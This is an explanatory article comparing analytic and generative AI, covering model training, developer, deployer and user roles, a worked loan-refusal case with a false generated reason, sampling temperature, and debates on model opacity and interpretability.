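# Generative AI, analytic AI, and responsibility for outputs nobody can explain

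## How a trained model is made, and who has a hand in its output

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in common use fall into two broad kinds. Analytic AI, or predictive AI, takes data about something and returns a class, a score, a forecast or a recommendation, such as a borrower's estimated chance of default. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images or code, usually in response to a typed request called a prompt. Engineers build most systems of both kinds by training them on data, and they often cannot explain why one of the larger systems produced a given output. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether anyone is responsible for an output that nobody can explain. The dispute depends partly on how these systems are made and who shapes their outputs.

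### Written rules and trained parameters

One way for a bank to screen loan applications by computer is to have a programmer write the rules. The program might refuse any loan above 40% of the applicant's yearly income, refuse anyone who has defaulted in the past five years, and approve the rest. Every refusal can then be traced to a line of code and to a person who made a choice, such as setting the limit at 40% rather than 50%. Even if the rule is a bad one, it is easy to find.

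Or the bank can collect records of past loans, mark which borrowers repaid, and let an optimisation procedure find the numbers. Somebody still chooses the form of the calculation. In one old and simple form, the estimated probability of default is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)}}$$

where each $x$ is a fact about the applicant, such as income or loan size. The bank's analysts leave $b$ and the $w$'s blank, and training fills them in. These numbers are the model's parameters. With ten of them, an analyst can still read the result: a large positive $w$ means that the fact beside it pushes the estimate up.

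Lenders can gain accuracy by giving up that readability. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained several models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications, each with eleven facts about the applicant and the loan, holding back 6,517 of the applications for testing. The simple form above wrongly declined 570 of the 5,095 borrowers who went on to repay. The most accurate model wrongly declined 40, and it also missed fewer defaults (364 against 473). It combines more than 1,600 small decision trees with two neural networks, and no analyst can tell from its parameters why it declined an application.

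In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy treated the two approaches as two ways of programming. In the older way, a person writes explicit instructions, while in the newer one, people choose a goal, a set of examples and a rough skeleton for the program, and a search procedure finds parameters that make the program do well on the examples. "No human is involved in writing this code," wrote Karpathy, who had tried to do it by hand and found it hard. When a program written as rules refuses the wrong people, a programmer corrects the rule, but the makers of a trained model with the same problem usually add examples of the cases it got wrong and train it again, without finding the fault.

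### What training adjusts

The skeleton Karpathy had in mind is a neural network: layers of simple calculating units that engineers call neurons, after a loose resemblance to the brain. A typical neuron takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a parameter (a "weight"), adds them up with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

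One neuron does almost nothing by itself, but many thousands of them in layers can detect very intricate patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of an image network may learn to detect edges and the deeper layers faces, without being programmed to detect either.

Training begins with weights that are more or less random. The training software feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes a single number, the loss $L$, for how wrong the output was. It then works out, for every weight at once, whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the loss, and moves each weight a small step that way:

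$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The software repeats this update over a huge number of examples. People choose the data, the loss, the layout of the network and the step size, and the weights follow from those choices. But the procedure adjusts each weight only to lower the loss, and it doesn't record what any weight is for.

Karpathy wrote in 2017 that typical networks might have millions of weights. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral unveiled Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters, in October 2026.

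### What a large language model does when it answers

A large language model is a neural network trained on text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). When someone sends it a prompt, the software around the model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the network's layers, where a mechanism called attention lets the calculation for each token draw on the tokens before it. The model then produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "We have declined your application because of your", it might give "credit" 31%, "income" 22% and "address" 2% (the figures are invented). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the letter is complete.

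The same prompt can produce different letters if the software picks each token at random according to the probabilities, but it will generally produce the same letter if the software always picks the most probable token. Neither method involves checking whether the letter is true.

A model that writes one token at a time may still do something like planning. In an experiment TIME reported in March 2025, researchers at Anthropic had their model Claude complete a rhyming couplet. Before Claude began the line, they found internal activity linked to its closing word, "rabbit". When they suppressed that activity, the line ended in "habit" instead. Many newer models also generate working before the answer, called a "chain of thought", by the same token-by-token process.

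Most developers reveal little about how they train such models. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in the United States, which published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe two main phases. In the first the network, which has 7 or 32 billion parameters depending on the version, learned to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. No one has to label such data, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. The loss is just the sum

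$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Two shorter stages on more specialised text and on long documents completed this phase.

The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. In the second phase, post-training, the team showed the model examples of good answers, then pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally rewarded it for answers that passed a check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. The whole process took about 56 days for the largest reasoning version on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, including about nine days of post-training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence of stages for a newer open model.

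The second phase uses far less text than the first. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the first phase. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 30,000 years to read the first phase's text. Developers therefore control most of the training text through filters and proportions, such as less of one kind of web page and more of one kind of paper. They come close to choosing what a good answer looks like only in post-training, and even there software generates many of the examples.

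### Developer, deployer and user

A finished model still has to be built into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The report divides the work from raw data to a product in use into six stages, which are sometimes carried out by different companies. For example, one company may run a customer-service chatbot on a model that another company trained.

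The developer, the deployer and the user each influence a model's output. The developer trains the model. It chooses the data, the layout of the network and the training method, decides which answers to reward, and judges when the model is good enough to release. The deployer puts the model into a product or service. It chooses the model and the task, writes the standing instructions that precede every prompt, and decides what information the model receives and whether anyone checks the output before it reaches the public. With a scoring model, it also sets the cut-off between yes and no. The user operates the product by typing a prompt or entering data, then reads the output and decides whether to act on it.

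Deployers and users do some of a language model's programming through their prompts, without changing its parameters. *Karpathy* (Trencseni, 2025) summarises a later talk in which Karpathy added a third way of programming to his original two, where the source code is a prompt in plain English. For example, a deployer's instruction to "always state a reason" can change every letter a bank sends out.

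One organisation can hold more than one of these roles, and the law defines them somewhat differently from ordinary speech. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds an assistant for its staff on a rented model could therefore be both the provider and the deployer of the assistant without having trained any model.

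Deployers who rent a model also know less about it than its developer does. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a forum on AI in British finance discussed how firms have limited insight into how outside models work and limited control over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice. A bank's letters might suddenly read differently even though nobody at the bank has changed anything.

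### A refused loan and a false letter

In an invented but ordinary case, an applicant asks a bank for £20,000 over five years. The bank has a loan-scoring model, an analytic system that its analysts trained on its past loans. The model takes in eleven facts and estimates the probability of default at 0.41. The bank refuses any application above 0.30, and a loan officer confirms the refusal.

The officer then opens the bank's writing assistant, a generative system that the bank built on an outside company's large language model. The officer pastes in the application and the decision and asks for a refusal letter that states the main reason. The draft is courteous and clear, and gives the applicant's frequent changes of address as the reason. The officer finds this reasonable and sends the letter.

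The applicant has lived in the same flat for nine years. Nor is address among the eleven facts that the scoring model takes in, so it cannot have been the model's reason, whatever the reason was. This means one can know that the letter is false without being able to explain the score. (For credit scores in the United States, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes, the reasons in such a notice must relate only to factors the system actually scored.)

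| | The score of 0.41 | The letter about addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The bank's analysts, who chose the past loans, the eleven facts and the training method | The outside company, which chose the training text and the answers to reward |
| Deployer | The bank, which set the cut-off at 0.30 and lets the score decide | The bank, which wrote the standing instructions and added no check on the reasons |
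| User | The loan officer, who entered the application and confirmed the refusal | The loan officer, who wrote the prompt, read the draft and sent it |

The applicant appears nowhere in the table, having had no hand in either output beyond filling in the form.

British financial firms report a similar division of labour. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of a survey by two British regulators, 56% of the AI systems that firms reported were generative and 39% came from outside suppliers. Firms were willing to use AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, to communicate with customers, but were reluctant to let them approve customer outcomes. The survey had 196 respondents, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe only those firms.

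False reasons of this sort have also turned up in research. Pratama and Tseng had a small language model write up the reasons for their credit model's scores. A separate method first estimated how much each fact had raised or lowered the score, and the language model received the strongest of these estimates along with the applicant's details. In the case they audited, a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The write-up attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had *lowered* the score according to the estimates. It left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. Because the software always chose the most probable token, it would produce the same wrong account on every run.

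That case shows that a bank can end up with a false letter, but it involved a single model of 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and Pratama and Tseng say explicitly that it gives no failure rate. Larger models can explain a refusal accurately, at least sometimes. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained another refusal, where the estimated risk was 70% and the limit was 25%, and named the length of the loan as the main cause. Its account matched the estimates it had received in every value, direction and ranking.

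The score and the letter each raise two questions. The first is what caused the output. For the score, the question is what in the eleven facts and the trained parameters produced 0.41 and not 0.25. For the letter, it is how a language model, given the whole application, came to mention changes of address. The second question is who has a duty to answer for the output, which could be the analysts, the outside company, the bank, the loan officer, several of them or none. Answering the first question does not necessarily answer the second. An engineer might trace the word "address" through every layer of the network and still not know who owes the applicant a correction. So the claim that nobody has to answer for the letter if nobody can say why it mentions addresses needs a separate argument.

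## What separates analytic AI from generative AI

The word "generative" has two meanings. Statisticians apply it to a way of building a classifier, and did so long before computers could write letters on request. In business and ordinary speech, it now describes what a product does, and most people would use it for the bank's writing assistant but not for its scoring model. Some systems are generative in one sense and not in the other.

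### Two distinctions that share a name

The statistical distinction is about how a classifier reaches its answer. Let $x$ be the facts about an applicant and $y$ the outcome, default or repayment. A discriminative model estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each outcome given the facts, and nothing more. Bishop and Lasserre (2007) describe fitting that probability directly to past examples as the most common approach. A generative model estimates $p(x, y)$, the probability of every combination of facts and outcome, and then works back to the outcome with Bayes' rule:

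$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Suppose that 100 of a bank's 1,000 past borrowers defaulted. Sixty of those 100 had missed a payment before they applied, as had 90 of the 900 who repaid. The probability that a borrower had missed a payment and defaulted is therefore 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the probability that a borrower had missed a payment and repaid is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For a new applicant who has missed a payment, the estimated chance of default is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%.

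With more facts about a borrower, the simplest generative classifier multiplies in the probability of each one, treating the facts as unrelated among borrowers with the same outcome. This assumption is usually false, which is why the method is called naive Bayes. If half the defaulters and a quarter of the repayers rent their homes, the two products for a renter who has missed a payment are 0.03 and 0.0225, and the estimated probability of default rises to 57%.

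Since this model describes what borrowers look like, it could also generate fictional ones by drawing an outcome at random and then drawing facts to go with it. But a bank has little use for fictional borrowers, so it would use the 57% to make its decision, as it would with a discriminative model.

The choice between the two depends mostly on accuracy and data. In their 2001 paper *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes with its discriminative counterpart, logistic regression. They proved that with unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. However, naive Bayes can approach its own best performance with far fewer examples. Under certain conditions, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts about each example, while for logistic regression it grows in proportion to that number.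 Experiments on 15 small datasets largely matched these results.

A language model can classify text the way naive Bayes does. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison using transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2,835 training runs on nine sets of labelled text. One of their generative classifiers was a next-token predictor. To label a film review, it placed each candidate label in front of the review, computed how probable the review's words were after that label, and picked the label that made them most probable, without writing any text of its own.

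Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and the technology strategist Peter High drew a newer, practical distinction for executives in *How Gen AI and Analytical AI Differ* (Harvard Business Review, 2024), calling analytic and generative AI "largely separate". According to a summary by the blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger, they distinguish the two by both purpose and data. Analytic AI works on structured data, typically rows and columns of numbers, while generative AI works on text, images, voice and other loosely structured material.

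Output separates analytic from generative AI better than data or method does. An analytic system returns a verdict on the data it receives, while a generative system returns new content. Data works less well as a criterion because a spam filter reads text, which would make it generative, even though its purpose is analytic. Method doesn't separate the two kinds either, since both use neural networks. When sorted by output, the labels describe a use of a model more than the model itself. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave language models the details of a loan and asked for two things in one reply, the probability that the borrower would repay, which is analytic output, and a brief explanation, which is generative output.

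| | Returns a verdict or score | Returns new content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models $p(y \mid x)$ only | A logistic scorecard | A translation model trained only to give French text for English text |
| Models $p(x, y)$ | Naive Bayes | A language model that has learned the probability of whole texts |

Responsibility depends mainly on the columns. A refused applicant has the same complaint whether the bank used logistic regression or naive Bayes.

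### The scorecard, worked by hand

Take a scorecard with two facts in place of the bank's eleven, and a different applicant. The bank's analysts have fitted three numbers to its past loans:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -3 + 0.5\,m + 2\,d$$

Here $m$ is the number of missed payments and $d$ is the applicant's debts divided by yearly income. The left-hand side is the log-odds of default, which is zero when default and repayment are equally likely and negative when repayment is likelier. An applicant with two missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.4 gets

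$$-3 + 0.5 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.4 = -1.2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.2}} \approx 0.23$$

The bank refuses anyone above 0.20, so it refuses this applicant. With one missed payment, the probability would have been 0.15 and the bank would have approved the loan. Comparing the two cases suggests how one might use a scorecard to find the reason for a decision.

The calculation involves no chance, so anyone who repeats it will get 0.23. It can lead to only two verdicts. If the bank records up to ten missed payments, and debt ratios from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01, the scorecard can receive only 2,211 different combinations of inputs. An analyst could print the verdict for each and read the list in an afternoon.

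### The letter, drawn at random

The writing assistant also computes probabilities, but it does so once for every token. The probability of a whole letter is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it:

$$p(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The probability of an exact text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If a letter has 100 tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.9, which would be very predictable prose, the probability of that exact letter is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. So software that samples its tokens will rarely produce the same letter twice, even for the same applicant.

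Most of this variation is harmless, like "we regret" in place of "we are sorry", but some tokens change what the letter claims. Suppose the draft has reached the words "refused because of your", and the model gives "missed payments" a probability of 0.5, "debts" 0.3 and "address" 0.2. (For simplicity, each counts as one token.) Missed payments and debts both raised the applicant's score, but address isn't in the scorecard, so a letter that gives it as the reason is false.

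Sampling from these probabilities as they stand would produce the false reason in one letter out of five. Deployers can often change this with a setting called temperature, written $T$, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 before the software rescales them to add up to one.

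| Temperature | "missed payments" | "debts" | "address" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the false reason still appears about one time in nine. Near zero it disappears, but only because a true reason happened to be the most probable. If "address" had started with a probability of 0.5, lowering the temperature to near zero would have put the false reason in every letter. Temperature controls how much the letters vary and has no connection with whether the reasons in them are true.

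An analyst can't print out every possible letter. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{100}$, or roughly $10^{470}$, different texts of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to list, and some of those are polite letters that give false reasons.

### Differences that bear on responsibility

A bank can count a scorecard's mistakes by comparing its estimates with who later defaults. Part of the count is a guess, because refused applicants never got the chance to repay, but each verdict has a right answer even if nobody learns it. The assistant's letter explaining the decision has no single right answer, because many different letters would be acceptable. The bank can check letters against narrower questions, such as whether the stated reason is among the facts the scorecard used, and get a failure rate for each question. But a letter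 could state the correct reason and still give the wrong deadline for an appeal. If a manager reports that the assistant is "98% accurate", that figure depends on which errors someone chose to check for, and the people who chose are partly answerable for the errors it leaves out.

The writing assistant also has no fixed job. The scorecard is used to answer one question from two numbers, so its developers can test it on the work it will do. An officer can ask the assistant for a refusal letter, a reply to a complaint, or advice on whether the complaint has legal merit. The company that trained the underlying model can't have tested it on each of these tasks for this bank's customers. The deployer and the user therefore decide more of what the system is for, and it is harder to settle which uses the developer should have foreseen.

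Random sampling complicates the question of who caused a particular letter. When the software draws "address", which has a probability of 0.11, the officer has typed the same thing that produced a correct letter a minute earlier. But only the individual letter is unpredictable. A bank that sends 1,000 of these letters at a temperature of 0.5 should expect about 105 of them to blame the applicant's address, and it could learn this by generating a few hundred drafts before launch. Treating the draw as a pure accident would therefore be misleading, since the deployer chose to use random sampling and could have measured the result.

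Turning the randomness off doesn't make a language model fully repeatable. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) explains that the same prompt, parameters and random seed can still give different text if the provider changes the hardware or software, or processes the request alongside a different number of other requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally the difference changes a token, and every later token then depends on the changed one.

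Analytic systems built from neural networks have a milder version of the problem. In the same study, which covered 180 text classifiers, changing the number of texts processed together did not change any labels at full numerical precision. At reduced precision, it shifted predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points and changed labels mostly in close cases. For practical purposes, the two-fact scorecard avoids this problem, but a neural scoring model with a hard cut-off may not. To reproduce a disputed output, an investigator may need a record of the machine and its settings as well as the prompt.

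Companies also tend to obtain the two kinds of system differently. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary, vendors usually build generative models and the companies that use them customise them, because training takes so much data and computing power. A bank's analysts can fit a scorecard on a laptop, though lenders also buy scores from credit bureaus. When a company customises a vendor's model, both companies influence the output.

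Finally, a generated letter reads like something a person has said. "We have refused your application because of your changes of address" sounds as if somebody looked at the file and reached that view, although nobody may have done so. Nobody would mistake a score of "0.23" for a colleague's opinion. The score can harm the applicant only if someone acts on it, while the letter can do harm because people believe it, starting with the officer who reads the draft.

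In *With Generative AI, Data Analysis Will Never Be the Same*, Davenport gives an example from his own work. He had Anthropic's Claude analyse a survey about the economics of AI, and Claude reported that many companies had been "stuck" at one stage of development for a median of six years. The survey had no question about how long companies had been at a stage. Six years was the median time that those companies had been using AI at all. Davenport and his collaborator questioned the finding, found Claude's reply moderately compelling and kept the finding in their report.

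These differences have little to do with whether anyone can explain the output. Pratama and Tseng's most accurate credit model is analytic, yet no analyst can read it.

### Whether generative AI can predict

Davenport and High distinguished analytic from generative AI more sharply than the evidence now supports. After listing tasks such as predicting when a machine will need service or what price a customer will pay, they wrote, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, "GenAI can't do these things because it doesn't deal with these types of data." If they were right, the type of model would show whether a bank's decision came from a prediction or from generated text.

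Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) took nearly the opposite view in the same magazine that year. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, they argued that generative tools are prediction engines underneath, even when they write or draw. This is true in that a language model predicts tokens. But predicting the next word of a letter about a loan is different from predicting whether the borrower will default, so their argument leaves open whether generative AI can predict defaults.

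Forecasting contests are a better test. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series in which bots compete to predict events that haven't happened yet. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. For the summer round, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

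The bots in these contests count as generative systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, their makers build them on general language models and don't train them on data about each question. The bots read the news and return a probability with reasons. In September 2026, one won the Metaculus Cup, which is also open to people, and others came second and fifth. On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the leading models level with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

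Four professionals still topped Wilson's individual rankings, and a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the best ten, trailing the professionals by about 12 points. The cup covers only about four months, so it can't show how well bots forecast over several years. But these limits concern how well language models predict, whereas Davenport and High had said that they couldn't predict.

Their claim is more defensible if it is about tables of numbers. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labelled examples and asked it to label new rows in a single reply, without tools. They varied the number of columns by mixing the original ones in random combinations, which kept roughly the same information. On 31 datasets, the language model was the only one of nine methods that became less accurate as the number of columns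 grew. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the more common class.

The model predicted badly from wide tables, but when Garnelo and Czarnecki put the answer itself in one of up to 60 columns, the model found and copied it almost every time. So "doesn't deal with these types of data" is the wrong explanation for the bad predictions, and their cause is still unknown. The test also barred the model from using tools, which there is usually no reason to do outside a laboratory.

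A language model with access to tools can use software better suited to prediction. Davenport reports that ChatGPT, given a two-line prompt, wrote code that dealt with missing data, tried several types of predictive model on a table and picked the one that fitted best. The forecasts then come from an analytic model that the generative model built. Davenport hesitated to recommend the method because small changes in the prompt's wording changed the results.

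An analytic model can also advise a generative one. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to predict which of 2,000 credit-card clients would default. They measured how often each system ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random client who paid, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The language model alone scored 0.72, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.79. When the prompt included the forest's estimate and only the eight facts that mattered most to the forest, the language model scored 0.78. It also caught 49% of the defaulters, against 37% for the forest. Telling it to "act as a trained Random Forest" made no significant difference. The study used one dataset and one language model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other lenders.

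For a product like this, each step has to be classified separately as analytic or generative. If the forest puts a client's risk at 0.15, the language model takes that estimate as input and returns 0.35, and the bank refuses the loan, the analysts who built the forest can fairly reply that their estimate would have led to an approval. Using an agent may also change people's roles. A loan officer who uploads a spreadsheet and asks a chatbot to build a scoring model is a user of the chatbot and, in effect, the developer of the scoring model. The officer may never learn how the chatbot treated the missing entries or why it chose one type of model over another, though both choices can determine who gets a loan.

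## What it means that nobody can explain an output

A system is opaque to a person when that person cannot find out why it produced a given output. It makes little sense to call a system opaque without saying to whom, because people differ in what they can see and understand. In the case of the two-fact scorecard that put an applicant's chance of default at 0.23, the applicant has never seen the formula, the loan officer has seen it but can't read log-odds, and the analyst who fitted it could explain the score in a minute.

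Whether an output can be explained depends on the question as much as on the person trying to answer it. The analyst can say why the score was 0.23 and not 0.15, but may not know why a missed payment counts for as much as it does, since that weight was derived from thousands of past loans. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers on AI use "opacity" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for the situation of the people dealing with it. To check the claim that nobody can explain an output, one has to know who tried, what access they had and exactly what they wanted to know, even though the claim sounds like a statement about the system.

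### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Most people can't read code or statistics. Some learned models are so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even an expert with full access can't follow them.

Publishing the scorecard would end the secrecy, and a patient analyst could make up for the loan officer's lack of training, but neither would help with a model that is too large to follow. The outside company's language model is opaque to the bank partly because the company keeps the parameters to itself, and partly because the bank's engineers probably couldn't make sense of them anyway. If the bank tells an applicant that "AI can't be explained", it may be attributing to the model's size a problem that comes partly from the bank's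 contract with the company.

Philosophers of science met a similar problem earlier in computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A language model's arithmetic seems to be essentially opaque to humans. A model with 32 billion parameters, such as the larger Olmo 3, does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A person doing one of these operations a second without stopping would need about 2,000 years to check the arithmetic for a single token.

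Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant. If the steps are large, there are few enough for people to know; anyone can list the 100 tokens of a letter in order. If the steps are single multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that any one of them has much to do with why the letter mentions addresses. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits AI better because it allows comparisons. The scorecard is barely opaque to an analyst, Pratama and Tseng's most accurate credit model is much more opaque, and a large language model is probably more opaque still.

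Checking a program's steps is also different from understanding them. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened on a particular run, with its actual data and hardware. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a balloon-borne telescope even when the algorithm and the code are sound. Similarly, if the two missed payments on the bank applicant's file belong to another customer with the same name, an analyst could study the bank's formula at length without finding the error.

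Designers can know which algorithm a machine follows without being able to check every step it takes. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a New York Times Magazine article by Oliver Whang, *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem*, on Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue assigned values to billions of positions, up to 12 moves ahead, using algorithms that its designers had written. Nobody could have checked all of that by hand, so the process was opaque in Humphreys's sense. But because the designers knew which algorithm it followed, Whang could fairly write that there was "no mystery" about what went on inside.

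The situation is nearly reversed for a neural network. Creel points out that an observer could trace every neuron's response in a smaller network, and so predict how it would classify an image, without learning why it got the image right or how much each neuron contributed. The observer would still not know the algorithm that training produced, despite knowing the one used to train the network.

### A complete explanation, and why a language model has none to read off

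The scorecard shows what a complete explanation looks like. It adds together a constant, a term for missed payments, and a term for debts, and the bank refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.20.

| | This applicant | One missed payment fewer | Debts at 30% of income, not 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Missed payments | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Debts | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
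| Log-odds of default | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.4 |
| Probability of default | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.198 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

The contributions of +1.0 and +0.8, plus the constant, add up to exactly the score the applicant received. The other two columns give the applicant something to act on or dispute, and anyone with the formula can check all of it with a calculator. Creel discusses the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's term for such models, "simulatable", which means that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.

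Even here, "the main reason" depends on a comparison. The contributions in the table compare the applicant with someone who has no missed payments and no debts. Suppose the average borrower has one missed payment and debts at 60% of income. Compared with that borrower, the applicant's missed payments add 0.5 to the log-odds and the debts subtract 0.4. An officer who wrote "your debts counted against you" would be right under the first comparison but wrong under the second. The formula also doesn't show whether missing a payment causes default or is only correlated with the cause, and it doesn't justify the cut-off of 0.20, which someone at the bank chose.

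Nobody can draw up a table like this for the word "address" in the refusal letter. The scorecard has a parameter for missed payments because an analyst decided to include them, but the language model has no parameter for addresses. Its weights help calculate tokens in every kind of text, from refusal letters to recipes, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of the weights.

The effects of the inputs also don't add up the way they do in a scorecard. Take a single neuron that computes

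$$a = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

with both inputs at 1. Its output is 1. If either input drops to 0, so does the output. Each input on its own therefore accounts for the whole output, and the two contributions add up to 2, twice as much as there is to explain. An analyst can adopt a rule for dividing the credit (Shapley values are a well-known one), but then the answer depends partly on the rule. In a language model, huge numbers of such interactions lie between the prompt and the word.

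### Opacity in practice and in principle

It matters whether people have merely failed to explain an output or never could. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw this distinction and conclude that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. Their case for opacity in practice is easy to accept, because the models have too many weights and connections for anyone to go through, and developers may replace a model before reviewers have finished examining it.

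Wood and Rebera's case for opacity in principle is weaker. They argue that a trained system has set part of its own program, not necessarily under human oversight, so people may not know which parts came from human choices and which from the data. But people may still be able to work out what the weights do now, even if nobody oversaw how they were set. The developer has all the weights and can run the model as often as it likes. Wood and Rebera also count cases where the underlying mathematics is not yet known as opacity in principle, but "not yet" describes a practical obstacle.

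Recent research gives some support to the more hopeful view. In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that networks look opaque largely because researchers have had bad tools and too little imagination. One neuron in an image model was a standard example of this opacity because it responded to two seemingly unrelated things, foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata found that the neuron responds to pointy things, including cats' faces and pool tables but not snails' shells. In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

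The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's estimate of roughly 90% for Qwen3-32B, but warns that it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1.7% because the model is newer and the count slightly different. In the Hindustan Times article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises the more basic doubt that researchers may learn some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they know everything it does. A neuron with a harmless meaning could also do something quite different in combination with others. And researchers could know what most of the parts respond to and still not know why a letter mentions addresses.

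Nobody has shown that these outputs will always be impossible to explain. If the opacity is a practical problem, how much of it remains depends partly on how much time and money developers spend on reducing it. A developer's inability to explain an output would then partly reflect its own past priorities.

### Whether analytic AI was ever transparent

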